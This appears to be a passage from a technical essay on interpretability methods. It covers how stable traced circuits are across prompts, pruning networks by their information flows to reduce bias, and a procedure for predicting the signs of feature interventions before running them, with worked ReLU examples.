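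A traced circuit must also be stable across prompts. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that circuits found with one sentence template don't always carry over to paraphrases, and that different contrast prompts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. On the two-names task in GPT-2 small, the ten heads ranked highest by their paraphrase-based method all belonged to the known circuit. This is good evidence that the method finds relevant heads, but its scores are unsigned, so they don't show whether a head's contribution is positive or negative.

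### Information flow and useful interventions

Some researchers measure how much information about a chosen quantity passes through each connection, instead of measuring signed contributions. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) defines this flow mathematically for brains and artificial networks, and argues that understanding it is essential when considering how to intervene.

*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) tests whether measured information flows identify useful targets for pruning a network to reduce bias while keeping it accurate. It ranks nodes and edges by the ratio of bias-related flow to accuracy-related flow, then prunes those with the highest ratios. This gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than pruning the same number at random. Pruning those with the lowest ratios did worse than random, as we would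 expect if the flows identified useful targets. Pruning nodes generally worked better than pruning edges. The paper also reports a case in which estimates based on correlations failed.

The results support using information flow to choose where to intervene. They don't show that information flow gives the direction of an effect, because a connection can carry the same amount of information whether it raises or lowers the output. The paper also found that bias began to rise again when the pruning factor became negative. Steering a feature past zero carries the same risk. If an edge adds 3 to one group's score and nothing to another's, removing it closes the gap, but reversing it creates a gap of 3 in the other direction.

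### Predicting signs before intervening

An arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues shows why a prediction should come before the intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98. An analyst could explain this by saying that the model kept the approximate size of the sum and added 9 to itself to get a final digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such explanations.

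A test of signs could work as follows:

1. Use one set of prompts to choose the features, the targets and the circuit. Fix the layers, the size of the change and the output measure.
2. On new prompts, record the ordinary activations and write down a signed prediction for each intervention, including the range that will count as no change.
3. Run the interventions in the original model, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to respond.
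4. Score the direction and the size separately, and report excitatory and inhibitory predictions separately.

The targets should include silent features, because one silent feature can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose a = ReLU(2x), b = ReLU(3x − 2a) and y = a + 2b. With x = 1, a is 2, b is 0 and y is 2. A trace of active units attributes the whole output to a, so it predicts that lowering a will lower y. But setting a to 0 raises b to 3, which raises y to 6.

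| a changed to | b | y | Change predicted from active units | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | −2 | +4 |
| −2 | 7 | 12 | −4 | +10 |

A small reduction in a confirms the trace, but ablating a gives the opposite sign, because b becomes active once a falls below 1.5. An analyst who includes b and its input of 3 − 4 = −1 can predict every row. A sign prediction is therefore incomplete unless it states the size of the intervention. The last row shows that steering a to a negative multiple can exaggerate an effect that ablation already reveals.

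The score needs a simple baseline. If 90 of 100 ablations lower their targets, always predicting a fall will be right 90% of the time but miss every case of inhibition. Changing random features by the same amount would show how often a change of that size produces the predicted result by chance. When attention is frozen, direct edges should not count towards the score, since they are almost certain to pass.

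Correct predictions on new prompts would support the claim that the circuit predicts the effects of interventions of the kind tested. To test the steps as well, the experimenter has to intervene on the intermediate features. If A affects C only through B, changing A while holding B at its original value should leave C unchanged. In the model that computes b = a and c = 2b, changing a from 1 to 0 while holding b at 1 leaves c at 2. The circuit that skips b, with c = 2a, predicts that c will fall to 0, so this experiment distinguishes two explanations that intervening on a alone could not.
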